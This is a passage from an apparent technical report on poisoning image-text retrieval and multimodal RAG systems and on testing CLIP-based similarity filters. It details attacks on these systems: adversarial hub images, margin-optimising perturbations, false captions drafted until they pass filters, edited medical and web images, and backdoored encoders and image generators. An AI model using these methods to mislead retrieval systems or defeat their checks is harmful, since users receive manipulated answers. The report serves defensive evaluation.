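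The raw check accepts all five images. The margin check correctly rejects the double match and the hub, but it accepts the image optimised for the target alone, which has the largest margin in the table. Raising the margin threshold would not help, because the check would reject the clean image at a much lower threshold than the optimised one. The margin check also wrongly rejects the genuine photograph, which has the same margin as the manufactured double match.

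The share leads to the same decisions as the margin if its threshold is set to 0.993, which is equivalent to the margin's threshold. An operator who accepts every share above one half would let the double match through, because with one competitor, a share above one half only means that the target scores higher than the competitor.

The hub image fails the check because the list of competitors happens to include another concept it was built to match. If it were a hub for food queries and the only competitor were "a car", it might score 0.45 for the food query and 0.10 for the car, and it would pass.

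Scores against competing concepts cannot detect a false caption on a genuine image, because they do not use the caption. A plausible image with a false detail is nearly as hard to detect. A picture of a red Eiffel Tower should still match "Eiffel Tower" better than it matches any other landmark. The operator could compare "a red Eiffel Tower" with "a brown Eiffel Tower", but that would only show which colour is in the picture, and someone would still have to know which colour is right. The scores have a better chance of catching misleading text in an image. If a photograph of a dog with dollar signs on it comes up for "piggy bank", the competing concept "a dog" may still score high enough to make the margin small.

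### Choosing the competitors

All of these scores depend on the list of competitors. Adding a concept to the list can lower an image's margin or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. A longer list therefore catches more wrong images but also rejects more correct ones.

Suppose an attacker plants a photograph of a wolf for the query "husky", and it scores 0.29 for "husky", 0.31 for "wolf" and 0.15 for "cat". If "cat" is the only competing concept, the margin is 0.14 and the image passes. Adding "wolf" lowers the margin to −0.02, so the image fails. When the competing concepts don't include what the image actually shows, the score compares the image with things it doesn't resemble.

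Listing a near-synonym as a competitor causes the opposite error, in which the check rejects a correct image. If a photograph of a sofa scores 0.30 for "sofa" and 0.295 for "couch", the check rejects it because the margin is only 0.005. More specific terms can be worse, because CLIP tends to score them higher than general ones. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) gives the example of a photograph labelled "daisy" that scores 0.319 for "daisy" and 0.348 for "blue-eyed african daisy". The margin is −0.029, and the share of "daisy" against this one competitor is about 5 percent.

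An operator can choose competitors in several ways:

- **A fixed list** of classes or dictionary words is cheap to use, because the system can encode the words once and keep their vectors. It will miss anything that its authors left out, and a dictionary also brings in unsuitable entries. In another example from Ansari and colleagues, a photograph of a beach scores 0.275 for "beach" and 0.315 for "costa rica", although it does not show Costa Rica. They suggest that CLIP's training data may associate the country with beaches.

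- **Nearest neighbours in text space** are the words whose text vectors lie closest to the query's. For "husky" this should find "wolf" and "malamute", which are exactly the competitors that a verifier needs. But it should also find "sled dog", which describes many correct images.

- **Proposals from a language model** can use knowledge about which things people confuse. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that concepts produced this way can be hallucinated or incomplete. They collected descriptions of each class from websites first and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write concepts based on those descriptions.

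NegLabel avoids synonyms by choosing words far from the known classes in text space. This reduces false alarms, but it also removes "wolf" from the competitors for "husky". NegLabel measures how far a word is from the classes by taking the 5th percentile of its distances to all of them, so with 1,000 classes, a word can be very close to a few dozen of them and still count as distant. This problem does not arise when there is only one target concept.

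A competing description is harmful if a correct image could also fit it. Text similarity alone cannot detect this, because "wolf" and "sled dog" may be equally close to "husky", even though only "sled dog" can also describe a husky. Ansari and colleagues use a language model to run a simpler version of this test. For each negative label, they first ask whether it is a proper noun. They then find the ten known classes with the closest text vectors and ask whether the label is a subcategory of any of them. They remove the label if either answer is yes. They considered using WordNet's hierarchy, but it places "african daisy" beside "daisy" instead of below it.

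A verifier would need to filter out synonyms and broader categories as well as subcategories. Even a careful check for subcategories of "sofa" might keep the synonym "couch" and the broader category "furniture" as competitors, although both describe every correct image of a sofa.

Another option is to generate competitors from the image itself. Ming and colleagues criticise an earlier method that did this with a text generator trained on top of CLIP's image encoder, because the generated labels may not differ in meaning from the known classes. With poisoned images, a perturbation that moves CLIP's image vector also changes the generator's input, so the generated competitors may not include the true content.

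### Photographs that really show two things

Even a perfect list of competing concepts does not help with a photograph that correctly matches two concepts. In *GL-MCM*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier detection methods for assuming that an image contains one centred object. Their method adds scores for parts of the image to the score for the whole image.

Ansari and colleagues instead write a joint caption. One of their photographs shows a bee on a flower. It scores 0.302 for "bee" and 0.319 for "tickseed sunflower", so a margin check for "bee" rejects it. The text "bee and tickseed sunflower" scores 0.344, which suggests that both things are present. If only the flower were there, adding "bee" to the text should leave the score unchanged or lower it. They compute

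$$S_{MM}(x)=\max_{i,j}\frac{e^{s(x,t_{ij})/\tau}}{e^{s(x,t_{ij})/\tau}+e^{s(x,n_j)/\tau}}$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the joint text for known class $i$ and negative label $j$. They try the five best-matching known classes with the five best-matching negative labels, which makes 25 joint texts. At a temperature of 0.01, the caption about the bee and the flower gives 0.92. They multiply the result by 2 and add it to NegLabel's score.

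This correction may accept poisoned images that the margin rejected. The double match in the table has scores of 0.31 and 0.30. If the two texts have a cosine of 0.5 and the joint caption's vector lies halfway between theirs, the image's cosine with the joint caption is $0.61/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.35, and the formula gives 0.99. The correction would then accept the poisoned image along with genuine photographs. This is only an estimate, because CLIP's vector for a joint caption need not lie exactly halfway, but an image built to match both concepts will probably match a sentence that names both.

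### How an attacker can adapt

An attacker who knows about the margin can optimise it directly. The same encoder computes both scores, so projected gradient descent can raise the target's score and lower the competitor's at the same time. If there are several competitors, each step lowers whichever competing score is currently highest.

The geometry leaves plenty of room for this. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors of the target and the competitor, with cosine $r$. The vector of length 1 with the largest margin points in the direction of $a-b$. Its margin is

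$$\lVert a-b\rVert=\sqrt{2-2r}$$

and its cosine with the target is $\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$. For two similar texts with $r=0.8$, the margin is 0.63 and the target's score is 0.316, which passes both thresholds in the table. As with the double matches in the previous section, an image encoder may not reach this exact point, but an attacker needs a margin of only 0.05.

Fort tested such an attack on CLIP, using the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, as the known classes and the ten categories of CIFAR-10 as the outside classes. He altered 128 outside images to look to CLIP like members of the known classes, then measured AUROC, the probability that a random image from a known class scores higher than a random outside image. Guessing gives 50 percent. The margin's AUROC was 94.68 percent on unaltered images and fell below 10 percent after the attack, so the altered outside images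 usually scored higher than images from the known classes. The attack changed no colour value by more than 1/255, a sixteenth of the limit that Zhang and colleagues allowed.

Fort enlarged the small images before attacking them, which gave the attack many more pixels to change. In a separate test on a detector without CLIP, attacking at the original size of 32 by 32 pixels did far less damage. Ordinary photographs are large, so the result for enlarged images is probably more relevant to search.

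However an attacker optimises an image, it cannot pass a positive threshold for two queries that are on each other's lists of competitors. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are on each other's lists. An image's margin for "cat" is at most its cosine with "cat" minus its cosine with "dog", and its margin for "dog" is at most the negative of that difference. These bounds sum to zero, so the two margins cannot both be positive. The attacker can still plant a separate image for each query, or use one image for several queries that are not on one another's lists.

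### How a defender can respond

A defender could hide the list of competitors, or draw a new one for every check, so that the attacker would not know exactly which scores to lower. Fort's experiment does not test this defence, because his attack optimised the same score, with the same words, as the detector. The benefit would probably be modest, because a useful competitor has to be something that people could confuse with the target, so an attacker can guess many of the words and lower the scores for all of them. An image optimised for the target alone may also pass even if the attacker knows nothing about the list, as in the table.

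Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalisation against hubs that were not designed to evade it, and left stronger attacks that were for future work. Their results for general hubs therefore show how well the method works against an attacker who has not prepared for it.

Adding a second encoder makes a bigger difference, because a perturbation computed for one model may not affect another. Zhang and colleagues built hubs on substitute models and tested them on encoders that the attack had not used. The hub came first for about 76 percent of queries on a CLIP model with a Vision Transformer, but for only 0.1 percent on one with a ResNet. A second encoder can therefore be very useful if it differs enough from the one under attack, but another CLIP model may not differ enough. These tests measured search results, not whether a second encoder's margin would correctly verify an image.

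The attacker can also optimise against both encoders at once by adding their objectives together, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a way to make hubs work on more systems. Fort tested a joint attack on two detectors that do not use CLIP and that measure how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes. When he attacked the detectors separately, their AUROC fell from about 97 percent to about 69 percent. When he averaged their scores and attacked the average, AUROC fell from 97.69 to 78.64 percent. The second model made the attack less effective but did not stop it, and both models were of the same general kind.

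## Attack experiments: images built to match the wrong queries

The geometry of CLIP's vector space guarantees that some points lie close to many texts, but not that an image can be encoded at one of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by building hubs, which are images that lie close to many texts, and counting how many searches ranked each one first. Other researchers built an image to match a single query, or checked whether a planted image changed a model's answer.

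### One image for 25,000 captions

The main test used 5,000 photographs from COCO, also called MS COCO. Each photograph has five captions written by people, and the 25,000 captions served as queries. To build each hub, the researchers averaged the vectors of 100 random captions and perturbed a random photograph from the collection, within a fixed limit, to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,c\big),\qquad c=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}q_i$$

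Here $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ is the change to its pixels, $f$ is the image encoder and $q_i$ is the vector of caption $i$. They added the altered photograph to the collection, ran all 25,000 searches, and repeated the procedure for 100 hubs.

With ImageBind, an encoder for six kinds of input including images, text and sound, an adversarial hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. The most common natural hub in the same collection ranked first for 102, and a few of those results were probably correct, since every photograph has five captions of its own. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP, which adds sound to CLIP, were also vulnerable.

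| Encoder | Correct image first, no hub | Correct image first, with hub | Hub first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% |
| OpenCLIP, Vision Transformer | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% |

With ImageBind, the correct image appeared among the first ten results for 81.0 percent of captions before the attack and 79.8 percent after it. The drop is small because a single hub takes up only one place. An operator who measures search quality by the first ten results would hardly notice the attack, even though a system that passes only the top image to a generator would pass on the wrong image for most queries.

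The hub wins so often because its similarity to captions is, on average, higher than that of a correct photograph. In ImageBind, photographs averaged a cosine of 0.311 with their own captions, while the hub averaged 0.392 with captions on all kinds of subjects. A threshold on raw similarity that accepts a typical correct photograph would therefore also accept the hub for most queries.

These figures also show how close an image can get to the best possible direction. The centre of all the caption vectors has an average cosine of 0.454 with the captions, and no other vector of length 1 can have a higher average. (Captions have an average cosine of 0.219 with one another, so the formula for $n$ texts predicts about $\sqrt{0.219}=0.47$.) Dividing the hub's average cosine of 0.392 by 0.454 gives 0.86, which is roughly the cosine between the hub and that centre, so the hub was about 30 degrees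 from the best direction. An ordinary photograph starts almost at a right angle to the texts, with an average cosine of 0.014.

The exact choice of centre matters little, as long as it summarises many captions. When Zhang and colleagues aimed at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the caption vectors, the hub ranked first for 85.3 percent of queries, about the same as with the average. Aiming at the most central single caption gave only 11.8 percent. Averaging many more than 100 captions added little, probably because 100 random captions already estimate the centre well. Halving the permitted pixel change weakened the attack, but the hub still ranked first for 62.8 percent of queries.

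Searches that start from a photograph are harder to attack than text searches. On a collection of 200 bird pictures, a hub for OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer ranked first for only 4.1 percent of photographic queries. The researchers attribute the difference to the modality gap, meaning that images lie closer to each other than to text. Two random images have an average cosine of 0.292 in ImageBind, so a hub needs a higher score to outrank the ordinary pictures for an image query than for a text query, where a moderate score is enough.

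### Hubs for a single topic

A general hub is easy to notice because the same advertisement appears for nearly every search. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built hubs for particular concepts. For some hubs, they averaged all the captions that contained a chosen word. For others, they sorted the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning and averaged one cluster.

The word-based hubs ranked first for 28.6 percent of the captions containing the word, and the cluster-based hubs ranked first for every caption in their cluster. This may be partly because captions containing a word such as "white" can be about snow, cats or kitchens, and their vectors point in different directions.

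Cluster-based hubs were easier to notice than word-based ones. Across the full set of captions, a word-based hub ranked first for 0.2 percent, while a cluster-based hub ranked first for 8.6 percent, or about 2,150 captions. That is about twenty times as many as for the most common natural hub. Most users would never see a cluster-based hub, but an operator could find it by counting how often each image is retrieved.

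The perfect score for clusters has a weakness as evidence, because the researchers built each hub from the same captions that they tested it on. A later experiment in the same paper avoids this. The researchers built hubs from captions in other datasets and tested them on MS COCO captions about the same topic:

| Source of the captions used to build the hub | General hub first | Topic hub first, by cluster |
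|---|---|---|
| Video clips (MSR-VTT) | 35.8% | 91.1% |
| Sound recordings (AudioCaps) | 10.6% | 96.7% |
| Bird photographs (CUB-200) | 4.8% | 71.6% |

An attacker who wants to win searches on one topic therefore needs to know little about what people type. Descriptions of sounds were enough to build hubs that won nearly all the matching searches for photographs. The test still gave the attacker some help, because the researchers used the MS COCO captions to set the cluster boundaries.

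### Encoders the attacker has not seen

All of these attacks assume that the attacker has a copy of the encoder. Zhang and colleagues also tested hubs built on substitute models, optimising each hub on three of four encoders and trying it on the fourth. The hubs worked well on OpenCLIP's Vision Transformer but hardly at all on its ResNet. They trace the difference to the substitutes. Those for the Vision Transformer included ImageBind, which reuses that model's core, so the attacker had something close to a copy. Hubs did about as badly on AudioCLIP as on the ResNet, ranking first for only 0.2 percent of queries, compared with 0.02 percent for random choice.

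An attacker without a similar model can instead query the target encoder many times and keep the changes that raise the score. This worked on every encoder, but poorly. The resulting hubs ranked first for 5.0 percent of captions on the ResNet and 0.7 percent, or about 175 captions, on the Vision Transformer. That is still more captions than any natural hub ranked first for in the ImageBind test.

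The researchers also attacked an example image-search application from Pinecone, which sells a database for searching vectors. The application used its own variant of CLIP, and the attacker had only a public one. The queries were photographs of birds, the harder case for an attacker. The hub ranked first for 7.5 percent of queries and appeared among the first five for 31.7 percent. An image placed at random among 200 would reach the first five 2.5 percent of the time.

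This makes it plausible that hubs would work against a commercial system whose exact encoder is secret. But the target was a tutorial application with a small collection and no moderators, and the researchers planted the hub themselves. Like the other experiments described here, this one measures what happens after someone plants a poisoned image and doesn't estimate how often people plant them in real services.

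### One image for many wordings of a request

*Poison once, fool many*, by Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues, presents an attack called Collisio that aims a single image at one request, however the user phrases it. For example, someone looking for a film about climate change might type "global warming documentary" or "film about rising temperatures". The target is broader than one exact query but narrower than the whole topic a hub covers.

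The attacker starts with one known query and collects variants of it by replacing words with synonyms, having a language model paraphrase it, or having a model caption the images that the search system returns. The attacker then perturbs an image to raise the sum of its cosine similarities with all the variants. For vectors of length 1, that sum is largest when the image's vector points towards the variants' average, so a Collisio image is in effect a hub for variants of a single query.

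Each photograph in MS COCO and Flickr30k, another public collection, has captions written by several people. Lazzaro and colleagues gave the attacker one caption and searched with the others, which the optimisation never used. The planted image was originally a random photograph of something else, and the attack succeeded if it ranked first. The figures below are for Flickr30k, with 1,000 test photographs and the smaller of two limits on the pixel changes. BLIP-2 is a newer image-text model that can rank images by cosine similarity or by a learned score for whether an image and a text belong together.

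| Encoder and ranking method | Attacker knows the exact query | New wording, no variants used | New wording, best result with variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Vision Transformer | 100% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| CLIP, ResNet | 99.8% | 89.4% | 95.8% |
| BLIP-2, cosine | 85.2% | 31.0% | 38.6% |
| BLIP-2, learned match score | 38.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% |

The variants add little to the attack on CLIP. An image aimed at one caption already wins about nine in ten searches with a different caption, so rewording a query gives almost no protection. BLIP-2 is much harder to attack. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that it aligns images and texts more tightly, so a small change of wording moves the query further from the planted image. BLIP-2 is also better at ordinary search. It ranks the correct image first for 85.1 percent of captions, compared with 61.2 percent for CLIP's Vision Transformer.

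The variants can also make the attack worse, contrary to the paper's claim that they always help. When the attacker used 15 captions written for the single top search result, success against BLIP-2 with cosine ranking fell from 31.0 to 24.3 percent. The captions may have included details of that photograph that the user's query did not mention. The best results for CLIP also came from captions of retrieved images, so the attacker must be able to search the target system. With only a language model's paraphrases, the success rate against the Vision Transformer was 91.0 percent.

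In the bottom row of the table, the attacker optimised the cosine, but the system ranked images by the learned match score. The planted image seldom came first, but for new wordings it reached the first five about 72 percent of the time. A system that passes five images to a generator would therefore usually include it. An attacker who optimised the match score directly might do better, but the experiment did not include this attack.

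Lazzaro and colleagues then checked how a planted image affects unrelated searches. With the larger pixel limit, the share of other queries for which CLIP's Vision Transformer ranked the correct image first fell from 61.1 to 58.3 percent, so an image aimed at one query displaced the correct result for about three in 100 others. The modality gap may explain this displacement, because a perturbation that moves an image's vector towards one text also moves it closer to the region where all the texts lie. For BLIP-2 with cosine ranking, the share hardly changed, from 85.1 to 85.0 percent.

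### From a retrieved image to a wrong answer

In a system that writes answers, ranking the planted item first is not enough for the attack to succeed, because the generator must also base its answer on that item. If the system retrieves the item for 90 percent of the target questions and the generator uses it in 60 percent of those cases, the attacker gets the desired answer for 54 percent of the questions. Success rates from these experiments are therefore not directly comparable with those from the search experiments above.

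Liu and colleagues planted five image-text pairs for each target query in a knowledge base of 481,782 pairs, or about one in 96,000. In the most successful attack, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98 percent of the queries. A large knowledge base offers little protection by size alone, because the system uses only the few entries closest to the query.

The attacker in that experiment knew each query exactly, including the user's photograph. An attacker who has the photograph can plant a copy of it beside a false text, and no other image will match it better. The result is relevant to queries that contain well-known pictures, but it is weaker evidence about photographs that users have just taken. The researchers also tested only 50 queries per dataset.

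Ha and colleagues planted one image-caption pair per question. Without full access to the system, they got it to give the attacker's answer to up to 56 percent of questions on MultiModalQA, a set of questions that draw on both images and text. The planted pairs also worked with four different retrievers without further optimisation, unlike the hubs that failed on unrelated encoders. This is probably because many of the planted pictures show the subject of the question with a false detail, so any competent encoder will match them to the question.

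In their other attack, the researchers used a single entry for all questions, and accuracy fell to 0 percent in the worst case. The system stops giving correct answers, but unlike in the attack behind the 56 percent figure, the attacker does not choose a specific false answer for each question.

*PoisonedEye*, by a different team (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reduced the number of planted items needed for a targeted attack on image questions to one per query. It also extended the attack from one query to a whole class of queries, much as a topic hub does for search, so the attacker only has to predict what kind of question a user will ask.

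Most of these attacks plant a false text along with the image, so they don't show how much of the damage comes from the image. *Vis-Poison* (2026) tests poisoned images as the only false evidence. In knowledge bases of 30,000 items, the complete attack succeeded in about 40 to 65 percent of cases, with generators including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6. Changing the generator while keeping the same collection and pipeline changed the results by about four percentage points at most.

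What the generators had learned in training gave only partial protection. Poisoned images produced the attacker's answer 63.3 percent of the time on average for easy questions, and more often for hard ones. *Vis-Poison* reports that a poisoned image can change an answer even when the generator learned the correct one in training. An operator cannot rely on the generator to detect such contradictions, which is a reason to verify images before the generator receives them.

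### Pictures of documents

Some systems store each page of a document as a picture, so the same attacks apply to reports and manuals. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) attacked two retrievers for such pages, DSE and ColPali. A single altered screenshot reached the first ten results for 41.9 percent of queries with DSE and 26.4 percent with ColPali. The rate was much higher for hubs in MS COCO, where the altered photograph reached the first ten for about 99 percent of captions with ImageBind. Both the retrievers and the collections differ, so it is unclear which explains the gap.

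*One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) measured the attack's effect on the written answer. One poisoned page could affect either a chosen query or, in a universal attack, queries in general. But the universal attack failed when the attacker had no access to the models, which fits the poor transfer of hubs between unrelated image encoders. For both photographs and document pages, a universal attack seems to depend heavily on knowing the encoder or having a closely related one.

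### One text that matches many images

A text can also be a hub. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) looked for a vector close to the vectors of many images, and then for a text that the encoder places there. They tested the text on two collections of captioned images, MS COCO and nocaps, and in searches for text that matches a given image. For many images, the same text scored at least as high as the captions people had written for them.

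Text is harder to optimise than an image because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but not a word. The result is therefore evidence that high similarity to unrelated items does not depend on invisible changes to pixels. It also means that captioning software graded by CLIP similarity could get a good grade by printing the hub text for every picture, without analysing any of them.

An attacker could use the same hub text to defeat a check that compares each image in a knowledge base with its caption. Adding the text to a false caption could raise the caption's similarity to the image, although the added words would also change the caption's vector and might look odd to a reader. Deguchi and colleagues studied caption scoring and retrieval, not this use.

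### When the encoder itself is poisoned

So far we have assumed that the encoder makes mistakes but has not been tampered with. An attacker who tampers with its training can make it give a wrong image a high score. Suppose that poisoned training data taught CLIP to associate a small yellow square with the word "ambulance". A photograph of a bus with that square in one corner might then score 0.33 for "ambulance" and 0.14 for "bus". It would pass a raw threshold of 0.28, and its margin of 0.19 would easily pass a margin check. Listing more competitors would not help if the backdoor raises "ambulance" above all of them.

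BadRDM attacks image generators that retrieve reference pictures by poisoning both the picture collection and the encoder used to search it. The attacker adds a few harmful pictures to the collection and trains the encoder to place any prompt containing a secret trigger close to them. Prompts without the trigger still retrieve suitable pictures, so ordinary tests of search quality reveal little. When a prompt contains the trigger, the encoder gives it a high similarity score with a harmful picture, and a check that uses the same encoder would repeat the error.

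A second encoder can expose the mismatch only if it does not share the backdoor. Two models trained on the same public dataset may well share one. Huang and colleagues found an unintentional backdoor in such a dataset.

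## Filter tests: similarity scores of clean and poisoned entries compared

An operator can try to clean a knowledge base by discarding entries with suspicious similarity scores. This works only if poisoned entries score differently from clean ones. Suppose clean image-caption pairs score between 0.25 and 0.35. If poisoned pairs score between 0.05 and 0.15, a threshold of 0.20 separates the two groups. If poisoned pairs also score between 0.25 and 0.35, a threshold that removes half of them will also remove roughly half of the clean ones.

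Judging a filter requires knowing both the share of poisoned entries it removes and the share of clean entries it removes by mistake. A filter that discarded half the collection at random would remove about half of the poison, but also about half of the clean entries. Some of the studies below report only how much poison a filter stopped, so they do not show how many clean entries the operator would lose.

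### False captions on unaltered photographs

Edemacu and Shokri tested whether comparing each image with its caption would expose the false captions they had planted. They planted one for each of 230 questions from MultiModalQA and 2,511 from WebQA, a set of questions about web images. They instructed GPT-4.1 mini to write candidate captions that subtly contradicted the correct answer and sounded factual. In one example, the question is what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing, and the false answer in the planted caption is studs.

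Edemacu and Shokri computed each image's cosine similarity to its true caption and to the false one, using four encoders that handle both images and text (CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA). With all four, the two distributions overlapped heavily, and Edemacu and Shokri describe them as nearly identical. They plot the distributions but give no error rate, so it is unclear exactly how many false captions a particular threshold would catch.

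Some of this overlap arises because the attacker discards any draft caption that matches the image poorly. Suppose a threshold rejects 90 percent of the false captions that a language model writes. If the attacker drafts 20 captions and each passes or fails independently, the probability that at least one passes is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent. Drafts for the same image resemble one another, so the true probability would be lower, but the attacker can also write more drafts.

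Edemacu and Shokri set the detection threshold at 0.2 and report that true captions averaged well above it with every encoder. This is surprising for SigLIP, because Bangachev and colleagues found that matching ImageNet pairs averaged below 0.14 in all eight SigLIP models they measured. A threshold of 0.2 would reject most correct pairs in at least some of those models. The two studies used different images and texts, so an operator would have to measure typical scores on their own collection before choosing a threshold.

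With CLIP as the retriever, the system returned the false caption for 40.4 percent of the MultiModalQA questions, where it retrieved one entry, and 89.1 percent of the WebQA questions, where it retrieved two. Rewording the questions made almost no difference. With BLIP-2 as the generator, 50.0 percent of the MultiModalQA answers counted as successes for the attacker, more than the share of searches that returned the false caption. The researchers counted any answer that appeared in the false caption as a success, so some of these matches were probably coincidences.

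The attack succeeded most often with SigLIP on MultiModalQA, at 91.6 percent. The false caption had little competition there, because SigLIP had found the correct entry for only 15.2 percent of those questions before the attack, compared with 96.5 percent for CLIP. On WebQA, SigLIP returned the false caption for only 11.4 percent of questions.

### Chest X-rays with altered reports

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests seven filters on a system that stores medical images with their written reports. When a user submits an X-ray, the system retrieves the stored X-rays that look most similar and gives them to the generator along with their reports.

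The M3Att attack alters both the image and the report. The attacker sorts a sample of X-rays into 40 clusters and averages the vectors of the 50 images closest to each cluster's centre. The attacker then uses projected gradient descent to alter one X-ray per cluster so that its vector moves towards that average. Each poisoned image therefore works like the topic hubs in the previous section. GPT-5 rewrites the accompanying report in the same medical style, and might change "unremarkable" to "suspicious density", or "massive" to "moderate". The poisoned entries make up less than 1 percent of the collection.

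The table shows how often at least one poisoned entry appeared in the results for IU-XRay, a public collection of chest X-rays, with CLIP as the retriever.

| Filter | What it removes | Poison in first result | Poison in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 32.6% | 75.9% |
| Image-text consistency | Images that match their own report poorly | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| High-score cut-off | Results unusually similar to the query | 25.2% | 70.4% |
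| Low-score cut-off | Results not similar enough to the query | 32.6% | 73.2% |
| Image clustering | Images in very dense or very sparse clusters | 30.9% | 72.9% |
| Text clustering | Reports in very dense or very sparse clusters | 33.3% | 75.9% |
| Perplexity | Reports with improbable wording | 30.7% | 74.1% |
| Anomaly detection | Outliers among the top results | 29.6% | 74.1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective against every filter. Most of the table supports this, but image-text consistency reduced the rate for the first five results by almost a quarter, and the high-score cut-off did the same for the first result. The consistency filter may have helped because the perturbation made the image and its report match less well. It pulls the image's vector towards the average of 50 other X-rays, while the report still mostly describes the original X-ray.

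The table counts only successful attacks, so it does not show how many genuine X-rays each filter discarded. The two cut-offs also use a different score from raw similarity, because the query is an image and the system compares it with other images. A low-score cut-off is unlikely to stop this attack, which works by raising the score. The high-score cut-off can discard genuine results, because chest X-rays look so alike that their scores can also be extremely high.

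People could not reliably find the altered reports by reading them either. Two doctoral candidates in medicine searched 200 medical texts for poisoned ones. Even when 20 were poisoned, the average F1 score was only 0.49. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of poisoned texts that a reader flags with the share of flagged texts that are poisoned. The test was small, but it suggests that these reports contain few clues for a filter that checks only the text.

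The attack harmed the final answers less than one would expect from the retrieval figures. It reduced performance by an average of only 8.78 percent across the models and tasks Yang and colleagues tested, partly because the system often retrieved genuine reports.

### Photographs edited to show a false detail

The attack in *Vis-Poison* edits a genuine photograph that answers a question from WebQA, and it needs no false caption or adversarial perturbation. A model plans an edit that would make a chosen wrong answer look true, an image editor makes the edit, and the same model checks the result. For the question "How many toes does a rooster have?", the attacker would change only the bird's foot.

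The researchers tested 1,260 edited photographs in collections of up to 30,000 images from COCO or Flickr30k. The table shows how often each encoder ranked the edited photograph first for its question. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B is a newer model for comparing text with images.

| Encoder | 1,000 COCO images | 30,000 COCO images | 30,000 Flickr30k images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.7% | 66.8% | 70.9% |
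| SigLIP | 92.6% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 94.6% | 84.1% | 87.7% |

These rates are high for images that nobody optimised for a particular encoder. But COCO and Flickr30k contain everyday photographs, so the edited photograph was probably often the only one in the collection that showed the subject of the question. The rates may mainly reflect how well each encoder finds a relevant picture. If the collection also held the original photograph, the two would have almost equal chances of being retrieved, since the vectors of the original and the edited version had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in 98.9 percent of 180 sampled pairs.

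*Vis-Poison* then tests two filters on 180 edited photographs. TruFor, a forgery detector from 2023, looks for traces of manipulation in the image itself. It blocked seven of the photographs (3.89 percent). The average score was 0.11, far below the detector's default threshold of 0.5, so a slightly lower threshold would probably not have helped much.

The other filter checks a caption of the image written by GPT-5.4. One model looks for malicious instructions in the caption, and another compares its claims with information on the web. This filter blocked 41 images (22.78 percent). It blocked every sample from PoisonedEye, an attack that relies on written instructions. The edited photographs get past it more often because a short caption usually covers only the main subject. A caption for the rooster might mention the bird and the farmyard but not its toes, so it would contain no false claim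 to detect.

Neither filter uses a CLIP threshold, so these blocking rates are not direct evidence of how well one would work. The original and edited vectors are close, which suggests that a threshold would rarely separate them, but two image vectors with a cosine of 0.8 can still have different similarities to the same text.

A more basic problem is that the question does not contain its answer. The text vector for "How many toes does a rooster have?" is the same whether the right number is four or five, so a high similarity can correctly indicate that the picture shows a rooster, but not that it shows the right number of toes. As with the red Eiffel Tower, listing wrong details as competing concepts would help only an operator who already knew the correct answer.

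Small edits can change the answer. When six generators received the edited photographs directly, they gave the attacker's answer for 86.9 percent of colour edits and 83.0 percent of edits that replaced an object, but only 53.9 percent of layout changes. A photograph of a landmark in the wrong colour is easy to make and likely to mislead the generator, although most of the picture is genuine.

### Generated images that differ from the prompt

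*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar weakness in models that generate images from text. These models create a new image instead of retrieving one from a collection, but the results are a useful parallel because the test uses CLIP to decide whether an image matches a text.

The attacks plant a backdoor in the image generator. When the prompt contains a hidden trigger, such as an invisible character, the model changes part of the picture, so it might draw a cat when the user asks for a dog. The researchers first tried a simple detector that flags an image if its CLIP similarity to the prompt is low. They tested it against eight attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using prompts with and without triggers.

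| Attack | What the trigger changes | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | The whole image | 100% | 64% |
| PaaS | One object | 96% | 28% |
| Rickrolling, object version | One object | 96% | 36% |
| EvilEdit | One object | 87.5% | 50% |
| BadT2I, object version | One object | 56% | 44% |
| Rickrolling, style version | The artistic style | 64% | 32% |
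| BadT2I, patch version | A small inserted patch | 44% | 50% |
| BadT2I, style version | The artistic style | 32% | 36% |

On average, the detector flagged 71.9 percent of the triggered images and 42.5 percent of the clean ones. VillanDiffusion should be the easiest attack to detect, because it replaces the entire picture. The researchers' plots show clearly different scores for triggered and clean images under this attack, yet the detector flagged 64 percent of the clean ones, which suggests that the threshold was badly placed.

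Against the patch and style versions of BadT2I, the detector flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. This makes sense for the patch, because everything the user asked for is still in the picture. A wrong object is sometimes easier to detect, as the results for PaaS show, but against the version of BadT2I that replaces an object, the detector did only slightly better than chance.

BlackMirror uses a separate vision-language model to list a picture's contents, then compares the list with the prompt. It flagged 95.4 percent of the triggered images and 15.1 percent of the clean ones. Much of this accuracy depends on generating more pictures from altered prompts and keeping only the differences that persist. Without that step, the method flagged 93.1 percent of the clean images. An operator checking a stored photograph cannot use this step because there is no generator to run again.

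### Where a similarity filter works

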